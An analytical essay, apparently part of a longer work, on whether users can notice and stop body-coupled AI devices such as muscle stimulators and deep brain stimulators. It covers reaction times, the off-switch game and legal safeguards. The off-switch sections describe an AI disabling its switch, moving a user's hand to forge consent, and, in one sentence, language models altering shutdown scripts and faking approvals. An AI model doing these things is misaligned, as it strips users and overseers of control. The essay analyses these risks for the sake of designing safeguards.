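A device can speed up a contraction that has already begun because the muscle's electrical activity starts tens of milliseconds before the finger moves, and the device's current then builds up force faster than the person can. In a voluntary movement, the nervous system recruits small, slow muscle fibres before large, fast ones, which helps with fine control, whereas the current recruits both kinds at once.

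Twelve people tried the device. Pressing a sensor when a light came on took them 175 ms with the device and 199 ms without it. In a go/no-go task, they had to press when the light was green and keep still when it was red. Tanaka and colleagues compared their device with stimulation that came at a fixed time in every trial, whatever the colour of the light.

| | Triggered by the user's muscle | At a fixed time |
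|---|---|---|
| Agency rating, green light | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Agency rating, red light | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Reaction time, green light | 242 ms | 232 ms |
| Correct trials | 89 percent | 50 percent |

Participants took 258 ms to respond to the green light in practice trials without stimulation, so the gain in this task was about 16 ms. Some of that gain may be due to learning, because the practice trials always came first. The results show that muscle-triggered stimulation preserves far more agency than the fixed kind. Participants did not rate agency in the practice trials, so the results do not show that it feels the same as moving without help. One participant, who used the device while trying to catch a falling pen, described the split as "like 40%" device and 60 percent "my brain".

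The rating of 5.3 is close to the 5.1 that Kasahara and colleagues recorded for taps up to 80 ms early, though the two groups worded the question differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Tanaka and colleagues' device waited for the user's muscle, so the user's feeling of "I did this" is largely correct. Kasahara and colleagues' device sent its pulse before the user's own response, so she is right that she meant to tap but wrong that she started the tap. A rating of about 5 does not distinguish between these two cases.

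In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) tried a third way of preserving agency. They used magnetic coils on the head to stimulate the brain too weakly to cause movement. This made people respond sooner when they decided to move, but only by about 8 ms.

*体の動き出しは機械が、動く方向は人が決めるインターフェースを開発*, a November 2026 press release from the Japanese national research institute AIST, describes an interface that starts a movement and leaves its direction to the user. In an arm movement, force passes from the shoulder to the elbow and then the wrist. The device stimulates only the shoulder, and the user carries the arm in the direction she had prepared. In a test with 12 people, stimulation at the moment of a sound cue made the arm start 63 ms earlier than without stimulation. People moved in the wrong direction in 1.4 percent of trials.

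AIST does not report whether the participants felt that they had started the movement. A participant who said "I meant to do that" would be right that her arm went where she intended, but her answer would not address what started the movement. A single rating would combine the two questions.

In *人間機械統合システムにおける運動介入の透明性設計*, a research poster from AIST, Matsubara calls an intervention "transparent" when people barely feel it, and aims for assistance that users eventually stop noticing. One reason is safety, since a device that assists the left foot as the wearer tries to step with the right could make her fall. In an earlier version of the poster, Matsubara also wants users to be able to notice the assistance when they ought to. This matters for oversight, because users have little chance to spot a mistake by a device they never notice.

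### Intentions and movements that begin with an electrode

Stimulating the brain can alter a person's intention to move as well as the movement itself. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, studied seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When they sent current into the right inferior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulation on the left made patients want to move their lips and talk.

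After a weak electrical pulse, these patients knew that they had not moved. One 76-year-old man said, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth", according to Discover's *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although EMG detected no muscle activity. "My hand, my hand moved", a 42-year-old man said.

Desmurget told reporters that the stronger pulse may have reached areas that simulate how a movement would unfold. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* explains that the parietal cortex predicts what an action will feel like. On this account, the patients mistook the prediction for the movement.

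The opposite happened when Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex, an area further forward that helps to prepare movements. The patients firmly denied having moved, even though their mouths and limbs had visibly moved. Their denial went further than that of the participants who disowned a tap in the muscle-stimulation experiments, because those participants knew that the finger had moved and denied only that they had moved it.

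The British Psychological Society notes that other research has linked stimulation of the supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movements, with an urge to move. The urge can therefore arise from more than one part of the brain. When the 2009 study appeared, it was still unknown how the contributions of these areas differ.

Seven surgical patients are a small group, and researchers applied the current directly to chosen points on the brain, which no muscle stimulator or exoskeleton can do. The results still matter for brain implants. If a device could produce an intention, asking people whether a movement matched what they wanted would not reveal its influence, because they could sincerely say yes. These results concern momentary wishes, and the longer-lasting changes that some patients with implants describe raise separate problems.

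### What "I meant that" can show

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a user or her device pressed a button, and at first thinks the two equally likely. The user says she did it. The more often she would say the same about presses the device made, the less her answer should change the investigator's mind.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that she claims 95 percent of her own presses. If she also claims 5 percent of the device's presses when they are badly timed, her claim to have made a press raises the probability that she did to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95 percent. If she claims 70 percent of the device's presses when they are well timed, the probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 percent. She is equally honest and confident in both cases, but her claim is much weaker evidence in the second.

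If a manufacturer looked for overrides by asking users whether they had meant each movement, it would therefore tend to miss overrides that matched the users' intentions. Tanaka and colleagues relied partly on such reports, asking participants whether they had felt stimulation when they meant to keep still, or no stimulation when they meant to press. These reports work reasonably well for an unwanted press, but less well when the stimulation coincides with the person's own effort. A better record would include the time of each pulse and of the muscle activity before it, to within a few milliseconds.

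Users can also make the opposite mistake and blame the machine for something they did. In one condition of Kasahara and colleagues' second experiment, the current caused only a tingle and participants tapped by themselves. The average rating was 6.4 rather than 7, and the researchers suggest that the tingling alone made some people feel less responsible. The effect was small, but it is a reason not to treat a user's claim that "the device did it" as proof either.

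A movement that matches the user's intention is usually harmless, since she gets what she wanted. The exception is when she changes her mind. For example, the woman with the shears might decide to cut a branch, and the device might close her hand 80 ms before she would have. If her other thumb slips between the blades in that time, she loses a last chance to stop, and may conclude that she caused the injury herself. None of these experiments tested such a late change of mind. In the go/no-go task, the colour of the light showed people from the start whether to press.

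The problem could be more serious when someone is choosing between two acceptable options. If she hardly minds which of two buttons she presses, a machine might make the choice for her, and she might then find reasons for it. Kasahara and colleagues believe that stimulation could force choices that people later justify, but they excluded choices from their experiments and so have no evidence for this. It would be consistent with the Chicago study, in which some participants found purposes for pointless movements. A small bias of this kind, repeated over many choices, would be hard to detect from what users report.

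Software can also influence people's movements without their noticing. Kasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which clicks made by the computer and changes to a mouse cursor's speed affected how much in control people felt.

### Why a large override is hard to hide

Most participants did notice, however, when a movement did not match what they were trying to do. In the red-light trials with fixed-time stimulation, the average agency rating was 1.5, and eight of the 12 participants said that the system had taken over. "It was completely involuntary", one of them said. Most participants in the Chicago study also noticed the deliberate errors in their instructions. Mueller and colleagues cite other research in which timing, predictability and alignment with the user's aims shaped whether people felt in control, and an unwanted movement lacks at least the last of these.

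A system could not easily avoid this by dividing a large unwanted act into many small movements, because each movement would have to match something the user intended at that moment. To make the caretaker feel that she had turned the key herself, a device would first have to get her to want to turn it, and an assistant that can persuade her to turn the key has little need to move her hand with an electrical current.

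The premotor patients are the clearest exception, since they denied movements that other people could see. Distraction might be another, because people in the muscle-stimulation experiments were watching for a signal and expected to answer questions about what they had felt. Someone who lets a machine control one hand while she reads would give it much less attention. Nobody in these experiments wore a device for months, so the experiments can't show whether people become less watchful as they get used to being moved.

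Even people who notice an override may stop objecting to it. Three participants in Tanaka and colleagues' study lost interest when the fixed-time stimulation kept pressing the sensor for them, and one "just stopped paying attention". Participants who tried to keep still at the red light knew what the device was doing but rarely managed to resist it.

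## Whether the user can stop the system

The third premise is that the user of a body-coupled system may be unable to stop it. The woman with the shears noticed at once that something was wrong and said "stop", but the blades still closed on her thumb. Whether a user in her position could stop the system in time depends partly on how quickly people can react and partly on whether she can reach a control that works independently of the system.

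### How late people can cancel their own movements

A person who has begun to prepare a movement can still cancel it, up to a point. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) looked for that point by having people play against a computer that tried to predict when they would move. A review, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, describes the game.

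Each of the ten players had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random moments, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in brain activity that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. The researchers trained software to recognise this signal, and in the later stages it turned the light red whenever it predicted a press.

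Players pressed the button before the light turned red in about two-thirds of trials when its timing was random, but in only about a third once the computer was predicting their movements. If the light turned red more than about 200 ms before their calf muscle became active, they could cancel the press without visibly moving. If it turned red later than that, they could not avoid starting to move, although in roughly 15 percent of trials they stopped the foot before it pressed the button.

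The 200 ms figure is approximate. When a player did not move at all, she might have cancelled a press, or the computer might have predicted one she was never going to make. A second brain signal associated with preparing to move suggests that at least some of these trials were real cancellations. The boundary also varies between movements, and *Probing for Intentions* cites Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate of about 130 ms before the action.

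A device triggered by the readiness potential could move someone well before she would have moved herself, taking away time in which she might have changed her mind. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* concludes that no critical action should depend on such a trigger.

### A burst of current that ends before anyone can react

Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, measured how long it takes to stop a movement. Participants pressed a key when they saw a "go" signal, but on some trials a "stop" signal followed and they had to try not to press it. In the first two experiments, with 42 people, activity in the finger muscles began to fall about 147 ms after the stop signal. The usual estimate of stopping time, based on whether people pressed the key, was 207 ms.

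The muscle-triggered device that Tanaka and colleagues built delivers current in 40 ms bursts. If a burst begins and the user immediately decides to stop, the burst will have ended about 100 ms before her decision affects her muscles.

Faster reactions would not fully solve this. A person cancels her own movement by withholding the command her brain was about to send to the muscle. The stimulator's current activates the nerve close to the muscle, so she has no command to withhold. To stop the movement, she has to tense the opposing muscles, pull away or cut off the current, and each is a new action that takes time to start.

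She has a much better chance of stopping a longer movement. If a device squeezes the shears shut over two seconds, she can react well before the blades meet. The Chicago suit opens a window in several separate steps, which gives her many chances to object. A user can therefore stop a sequence of movements but not a single burst, so any protection against the burst has to be in place before it starts.

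If the system waits for the user's own muscle to become active, she can prevent the burst by keeping still, but she may lose a late chance to stop. In about half of the successful stops in those two experiments, Jana and colleagues detected a small amount of muscle activity that died away before the finger pressed the key. For about the first 55 ms, this activity looked much like the start of a completed press.

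Tanaka and colleagues' device responds almost at once, long before abandoned movements start to differ from completed ones. Its current could therefore complete a movement the user was about to abandon. The device might miss some of these movements, because the abandoned bursts reached only about half the size of those that led to a keypress. Tanaka and colleagues did not test such late changes of mind.

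### The off-switch game

A stop control is useful only if the system lets it work. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple mathematical game to find out when an AI system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for a person, and it has three options:

- act at once without consulting her, for example by disabling the off switch;
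- switch itself off;
- tell her what it proposes to do and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the robot off.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot is a muscle stimulator, and the movement it proposes is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She can tell which it is, and the stimulator cannot. The expected values, in an example with made-up numbers, are:

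- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the user's decision is best because she allows the movement when it would help and stops it when it would hurt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting without her approval or the robot switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or hurt. The robot needs no special rule for accepting being switched off, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

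People do make mistakes, of course. The paper also considers a person who errs less often when more is at stake. Her chance of allowing an action worth U is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means that she makes more mistakes. If β is 10 in the example, she allows 73 percent of the helpful movements and 12 percent of the harmful ones. Waiting is then worth about 3.4 instead of 6, which is still better than the alternatives.

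The result changes if the robot is certain that it knows what she wants. It then has nothing to learn from her decision, and it loses if she makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the person does not reason perfectly, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

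A perfectly rational person may also lose her veto if she and the robot have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the robot can then have a reason to disable its switch. The robot can always defer to a rational person who has all the relevant information, but it never needs to defer if it has all that information itself. The woman with the shears could see her thumb, so an assistant whose camera could not see it should have deferred to her. But an assistant that could see a second hazard behind her might have a reason to ignore her, even if it were trying to help.

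The original game treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. A worn device may have other sources, such as sensors for posture and muscle activity. If its software took the wearer's relaxed arm as a sign that she was content, it might give less weight to her saying "stop".

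### A veto that only sometimes works

In the original game, the switch always works when the person presses it. The following extension is an illustration and does not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper. Suppose that the user always makes the right decision, but that her veto takes effect only with probability v, perhaps because the movement is too fast. If the veto fails, the harmful movement goes ahead. Waiting is then worth

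0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − v) × (−20) = 6 − 8(1 − v).

| Chance that the veto works (v) | Value of waiting | Chance that a movement that goes ahead is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 percent |
| 0.75 | 4 | 14 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25 percent |
| 0.25 | 0 | 33 percent |
| 0 | −2 | 40 percent |

Waiting is better than switching off only if v is greater than 0.25. Below that, a stimulator that acts in its user's interest should not attempt the movement. It would gain nothing by disabling the veto, because even an unreliable veto makes waiting better than acting at once.

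The last column matters to anyone who takes the absence of a stop as a sign of consent. A completed movement is always one she wanted if her veto is perfect, but if she has no veto, completion is no evidence of what she wanted, and the chance of harm remains at the original 40 percent.

If the user can object only after a 40 ms burst starts, v is close to zero. The Chicago suit avoids this problem with an announcement and confirmation step, which lets the user refuse before any current flows. The announcement takes far longer than the burst, so it would defeat the purpose of a device meant to speed up someone's reactions.

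A system may have a reason to bypass its user if her veto mistakenly stops movements that she wants. Suppose the harmful outcome were worth −10 instead of −20. Acting at once would then be worth 2. If she stopped every harmful movement but also more than two-thirds of the helpful ones, waiting would be worth less than 2. This could happen with a device that treated every tremor of a patient's arm as a refusal. Its designers might reasonably want it to ignore some tremors, but then it might also ignore a real refusal.

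### When the system can move the hand on the switch

Suppose the woman with the shears has a stop button on her belt and electrodes on both arms. The system could bend her free arm away from the button, or make her press a "continue" button instead. Her pressing a button, or failing to, would then reflect the system's actions rather than her wishes.

A press that the system produces is no more informative than one produced by chance, so the robot in the off-switch game loses its reason for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a switch that responds to chance instead of the person's interests. If the action goes ahead with probability p, whether it is good or bad for her, waiting in the example above is worth −2p, which is never better than switching off.

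The paper also gives a more general formula. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, the action's value to her, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, and the second is the loss from being overruled at random. If the system decides whether her hand presses the button, regardless of U, then π′(U) is zero and only the loss remains.

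A robot trying to help her would therefore have a reason not to move her hand, since that would destroy information it needs. This argument doesn't apply if a fault, an attacker or a misaligned aim controls the movement, because the game assumes that the robot's goal is her good. Neither the Chicago study nor Tanaka and colleagues' study tested whether a system would interfere with a stop control in this way.

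A software agent can also interfere with human control. If it alters the script that would shut it down, as language models did in the earlier shutdown tests, the person's command still shows what she wants, but v falls towards zero. An agent that tampers with its feedback, for instance by recording an approval she never gave, falsifies the signal itself, which is much closer to moving her hand. Body-coupled systems are therefore not the only ones that can forge a person's assent.

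Controlling the user's body has two distinctive effects. First, as with the caretaker who unlocked the storeroom, a camera would show her pressing the button herself. Second, the device may control the hand she needs to unplug it, whereas someone who finds a false approval in a software log can still unplug the computer. Engineers often rely on a physical switch because software cannot operate it, but a system that controls the user's body may be able to operate the switch by moving her.

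### Six ways to keep or regain control

The most basic precaution is to limit the current or force. Tanaka and colleagues' software restricts the current to 20 milliamps, which they describe as 25 times below the safety limit. A limit works immediately, without the user having to react. But an electrically safe current can still close the user's hand on a blade, and someone who can alter the software can remove a software limit. A physical component that restricts the current is harder to bypass. An exoskeleton limited to a force the wearer can overpower would be too weak for the heavy lifting she may want it for.

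Another approach is to treat resistance as a command to stop, as the Chicago suit does. But a user who resists only enough to keep from moving must wait three seconds for the current to stop, which is a long time if the movement hurts. Depending on a setting she chooses, the software then either ends the interaction or skips only that movement, in which case she might have to resist the next one too.

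With a spoken command, the user can stop the system without overpowering it. But the Chicago suit's commands begin with the wake word "EMS", so a scream or a plain "stop" might have no effect. Even the correct command can only cut short a long sequence, and it would come too late to protect a thumb from a sudden squeeze.

If the system delivers current only when the user's own muscle becomes active, she can prevent a movement by keeping that muscle relaxed. Tanaka and colleagues also provide a touch button that turns the trigger off, which could prevent unwanted stimulation when the user is moving around or wears the device for a long time. This method suits a device that speeds up movements she already knows how to make, but it would not suit one that shows her how to open an unfamiliar window, because she does not yet know which muscles to use. A trigger based on brain signals could avoid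 relying on the muscle, but Tanaka and colleagues cite a system of this kind with error rates of up to about 30 percent.

A hardware cut-off that the AI system cannot reach breaks the circuit directly. Mueller and colleagues propose a kill switch for every system that controls a user's body, and call it a "relatively easy first step". They also want users to be able to find out easily that they can regain control. In the Chicago group's suit, which has 16 stimulation channels on each limb and 16 on the torso, a hand-operated switch would depend on a limb that the suit can move. A switch operated by breath or bite would avoid this problem. So would a switch that cuts the power when the user lets go, but only if the system cannot make the user's hand grip it.

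Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, argues that users of military brain-machine interfaces need a fail-safe and an "unconditional possibility to override" the technology. In her example, an AI system warns of incoming missiles and may suggest a response, but the user must be able to decide in time whether to carry it out. An unconditional override is harder to reconcile with devices that people wear to restrain themselves. A device that someone has asked for to help him stop drinking may not help if he can switch it off when he wants a drink. But if he can't switch it off, he has given up the protection that other users are supposed to have. A delay of a few minutes before the device releases him might be a compromise, unless the device is hurting him.

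A second person, such as a therapist or carer, can also hold the switch, and the system cannot alter that person's judgement by moving the user's arm. But the second person cannot feel what the user feels and also needs time to react. Mueller and colleagues note that a physiotherapist intervenes only now and then, while the user and the device interact from moment to moment. The user must also trust the second person, who could refuse to stop the device.

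Paralysis makes several of these remedies useless. A stimulator can still move the limbs of many people with spinal cord injuries, because the nerves between the injury and the muscles may still work.

| Remedy | Paralysed from the neck down but able to speak | Unable to move or speak |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on current or force | Works | Works |
| Stopping when the user resists | Fails | Fails |
| Voice command | Works | Fails |
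| Trigger from the user's muscle | Fails for paralysed muscles; a muscle she still controls could act as the trigger | Fails |
| Hardware cut-off | Works if she can use her breath, mouth or head | Fails unless someone else operates it |
| Second person | Works if the person is present and attentive | Works only if the person can tell what she wants |

The people who could benefit most from a device that moves their bodies may therefore have the fewest ways to stop it. A designer who tests stop controls only on healthy volunteers could easily miss this problem.

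### What the rules require

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can disregard or override the output. Those people must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Both requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

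Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 would help the woman with the shears only if her stimulator counted as high-risk. A medical stimulator that needs approval from an outside assessor could qualify, but a hackathon prototype probably would not. The article also gives the power to stop the system to whoever is assigned to oversee it. In a factory or hospital, that could be a supervisor or nurse, and the wearer might have no switch of her own.

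Devices that support the body need a safe state because just cutting the power can harm the user. An exoskeleton that lost power on a staircase could drop its wearer, so it might need to lock its joints or lower her gently. Switching off an implant can also cause harm.

The medical standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, which measure something in a patient's body and adjust the treatment in response. An adaptive brain stimulator works on this principle. The standard sets requirements for how manufacturers analyse, design and test these controllers. It also provides for a fallback mode, a safer way of operating that the device can switch to when normal control fails.

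An automatic fallback can protect a patient who is asleep, paralysed or too slow to react. But if it activates only when the device detects a fault, it will not help a patient who wants to stop a device that is working as designed. She would need a control that responds to her wishes, which is closer to what Article 14 requires for human overseers.

### Why a simple switch may be enough, and when it is not

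An obvious objection to the third premise is that a body-coupled system should be easier to stop than a software agent. An agent that has copied itself to other computers may keep running after someone shuts down the first one. A muscle stimulator reaches its user through wires or electrodes, and a switch in that circuit stops the current whatever the software does. A designer could add such a switch without solving any of the harder problems of AI alignment.

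The objection is largely right about devices that people can take off. If the woman with the shears had a switch she could work with her teeth, she could end a slow squeeze before it injured her, even if the AI model tried to continue. For a device like this, the third premise would be true only because no one had fitted a cheap switch.

An off switch does not protect the user from a single fast burst of movement, and some paralysed users cannot operate a switch. If the stimulator is implanted, the user may have no safe way to disconnect it. In these cases, the user may be unable to stop the system even if its designers were careful. Safeguards would have to work without relying on the user to interrupt a movement, through physical limits on force, a request for permission before each movement, or someone else who can intervene.

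The comparison with self-copying software also leaves out the possibility that one system includes both a device the user can switch off and software she can't. A user of the Chicago suit who cuts the current frees her own hand, but someone else would still have to stop the model, which keeps running on the company's servers and may be controlling other people's devices.

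## Devices that change what the user wants or that the user cannot do without

A kill switch protects a user only if she wants to press it. The woman with the shears said "stop" because she still cared about her thumb. The fourth premise is that a user's wishes may shift in the system's favour over weeks or years, or that she may come to depend on it, so that she doesn't stop it even though she could. The best evidence comes from people with deep brain stimulation (DBS), and it supports dependence much more strongly than such a shift in wishes.

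### Moving a hand and changing a mind

A woman can shout, pull away or complain to the manufacturer if a stimulator closes her hand against her will, but she has no reason to do any of these things if it changes what she wants. She then agrees when the device prompts her for permission, and she looks content to a bystander.

The off-switch game gives a way to measure the damage. In the earlier example, waiting for the user's decision was worth 6 because she stopped the harmful movements. If stimulation made her approve every movement, waiting would be worth −2, the same as acting without asking. The system would still ask every time and log her approval.

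Some changes in what a user wants are harmless. Someone whose tremor stops may want to go out again, and nobody would call that manipulation. A change is worrying when the electrical current produces it directly and it also makes the user less likely to object to the current. Stimulation during brain surgery has given patients a momentary urge to move, but the fourth premise requires a lasting change.

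### From a brain signal to a change in current

Doctors use DBS mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. A conventional stimulator, placed under the skin of the chest, delivers the same current all day, whereas an adaptive one adjusts the current.

Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how the system made by Medtronic, a medical device company that employs several of them, does this:

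1. The electrodes record the combined electrical activity of the nerve cells around them.
2. The stimulator measures how strong this activity is in a frequency band that a clinician has picked for the patient, between 8 and 30 cycles a second. The signal tends to be strong when movement symptoms are bad and weak when medication or stimulation is working.
3. The stimulator compares the signal with one or two thresholds.
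4. It raises or lowers the current between limits that the clinician has set.

With one threshold, the current moves between its lower and upper limits in a quarter of a second. With two, it takes two and a half minutes to rise and five minutes to fall, and stays constant while the signal is between the thresholds. Some earlier systems could reduce the current to zero, which sometimes brought the symptoms back, so clinicians now choose a lower limit that still helps the patient. Clinicians found a usable signal in about 85 percent of participants who were taking their medication.

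A second device, AlphaDBS, recalculates the current once a minute from a moving average of the signal. *Improvement of gait with adaptive deep brain stimulation* describes its rule as linear. One way to write such a rule is

I = I_min + (I_max − I_min) × s,

where I is the current and s is the strength of the signal, scaled from 0 to 1. If the clinician's limits were 2 and 3 milliamps and the signal was halfway up the scale, the device would deliver 2.5 milliamps.

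This control software is about as narrow as a thermostat, and it is debatable whether it counts as AI. It has no goals of its own and no information about the user's life, and it cannot plan to stay switched on. It also does not measure mood, so if the current made a patient manic, the software would keep adjusting the current to the movement signal until a person intervened.

The technology is already on sale. Medtronic (2025) announced US approval of its adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, when the system was already available in Europe. The company said that more than 40,000 people worldwide had received compatible stimulators, though they may not all use the adaptive mode. Newronika (2026), an Italian company, announced European approval for the latest version of its adaptive system in July 2026. That system, which sends brain recordings to a cloud platform, is still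 restricted to research in the United States.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main trial of Medtronic's system, which enrolled 68 people who were already stable on constant stimulation. The researchers aimed for at least half of them to keep roughly as many hours a day of well-controlled symptoms, without troublesome involuntary movements. Ninety-one percent did so in the slower mode and 79 percent in the faster mode, counting anyone who lost less than two hours a day. The researchers chose the two-hour threshold afterwards, and participants knew when they had switched from constant to adaptive stimulation. No serious adverse events involved the device during ten months of follow-up.

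More than two-thirds of participants preferred adaptive stimulation to their previous settings, according to HMP Global Learning Network. This result favors the treatment, but it can't show whether stimulation changes what people want, because participants were comparing two kinds of stimulation and gave their opinion while receiving one of them.

### A choice between mania and a bed

The best-known case of stimulation changing a person's mind is much older than these devices. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Maastricht psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began DBS, the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement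 returned, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

The doctors found no stimulation setting that relieved his disability without making him manic. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move acceptably well. They judged him competent to make this choice when the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose stimulation and the ward. They had him legally committed, as he wished.

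This case shows that DBS can alter a person's judgement. It does not show that DBS shifted the patient's judgement in the system's favour, because he chose stimulation while it was off and his mind was clear. If he had demanded it only while manic, his doctors could have discounted the demand, since they considered him incompetent in that state. He depended on the device because of what he would lose without it. An adaptive stimulator might not have helped, because a clinician would have had no safe pair of limits to set.

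### How often stimulation changes people

*Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, covers the brain area that surgeons targeted in the Dutch patient. Patients who became manic generally reported euphoria, grandiosity, racing thoughts and trouble sleeping, and some gambled or drove dangerously. The review links the mania mainly to the electrode's position and the stimulation frequency. Doctors can often reverse it by reducing the stimulation or using a different contact on the electrode, so the Dutch patient's dilemma seems unusual.

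Researchers disagree about how common and how serious such changes are. In *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders: The Futility of Denial*, Cyron (2016) notes that large studies from experienced centres tend to find milder psychiatric effects, which researchers have largely attributed to short-lived reactions. Experienced surgeons may well place electrodes more accurately. But an elated patient has little reason to complain, so some cases probably go unrecorded unless someone else notices the patient's debts or driving. Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also affect mood, which makes the effects of stimulation harder to identify.

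Studies of stimulation aimed at mood itself have included too few patients to support firm conclusions. *Long‐Term Efficacy and Resting‐State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Changes* cites one study in which four of five patients with bipolar disorder had an increase in hypomania, a milder form of mania, that resolved after doctors adjusted the stimulation and medication. Only one of the nine patients in three other studies became hypomanic.

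Interviews capture changes that a psychiatric diagnosis would miss. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes Parkinson's patients who said after deep brain stimulation, "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll". Other writers report that users of brain-computer interfaces see themselves as "active operators" and value the abilities the device gives them. Reactions can differ between people and, for the same person, from day to day.

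Richter also warns against drawing strong conclusions from such remarks. A patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence while the interviewer means self-determination. He criticises one philosopher for drawing conclusions about authenticity from a single patient's testimony, even though another had interpreted the same case as being about autonomy. The remarks show that some patients feel alienated, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

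Richter argues that only someone who still has an autonomous self can feel cut off from her own actions. If so, patients who feel like robots are less worrying for a safeguard that relies on objections, because they have noticed something wrong and can say so. The safeguard fails for a patient who feels entirely herself. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, note that people often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, and combine both into one coherent explanation of their decisions.

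### Whose judgement counts

Suppose a woman wants her stimulator to stay on when it is on and to stay off when it is off. Her doctor has to know which wish to follow.

The question is fairly easy to answer if she can make a valid decision in only one of these states. To do so under the law of England and Wales, she must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Meier and D'Sa call it a "threshold effect" when stimulation moves a patient above or below this standard. They recommend that doctors who find a DBS patient incapable of deciding change the device's state and assess the patient again.

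The case is much harder if a patient meets the standard for decision-making capacity both with a device on and with it off, but decides differently. This has been called a "supra-threshold effect". One fictional example is Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she refuses a demanding operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to cope with the surgery. She understands the choice equally well in both states.

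Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to deal with such a conflict. Their proposals are meant for decisions about other treatments, such as Ruth's operation, but the difficulties are greater when the decision is about the stimulator. The table applies the proposals to the woman who wants stimulation only while she is receiving it.

| Rule | What happens to the stimulator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
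| Follow her wish in the usual state of the device | It stays on if it is normally on | A device that runs all day always wins |
| Follow her latest decision | It depends on the state in which the doctor last asked her | Whoever times the appointment can decide the outcome |
| Follow her earliest decision | It depends on the state in which the doctor first asked her | It ignores what she has learned since |
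| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | She reconsiders and may reach a settled view | She is always in one state or the other when she reconsiders |
| Change the offer until she accepts it in both states | She might accept a lower current, for example | There may be no such offer |

Meier and D'Sa do not decide whether the stimulated or unstimulated self should prevail, because that would require a theory of which self is authentic. A device can become part of a person's identity, so they reject a general rule that the unstimulated self is the authentic one. Another of their fictional patients, Margaret, has epilepsy and suffers seizures when her stimulator is off. She finds it hard to retain and weigh information in that state, so switching off the device would not reveal her true wishes.

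### Advance instructions, a trusted person and time without stimulation

As a safeguard, the user could write an instruction before she receives the implant, such as "If I start gambling, turn it down, whatever I say." Stimulation could not have influenced this instruction, but she would have written it without knowing what life with the device is like. It would also have little legal force in the case where it matters most, when she remains competent but wants something new. Meier and D'Sa explain that an earlier decision does not bind a patient who currently has capacity. The instruction could still guide doctors if stimulation made her incompetent, as it did the Dutch patient.

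A patient could also ask someone she trusts to watch for changes. A sister might notice that the patient has started gambling long before a doctor would, because few clinicians know a patient well enough to recognise subtle changes. But a competent patient has to agree to her sister's involvement, and could withdraw that agreement once her wishes have changed. The sister might also prefer the patient to be more cheerful, or be tired of caring for someone who cannot move.

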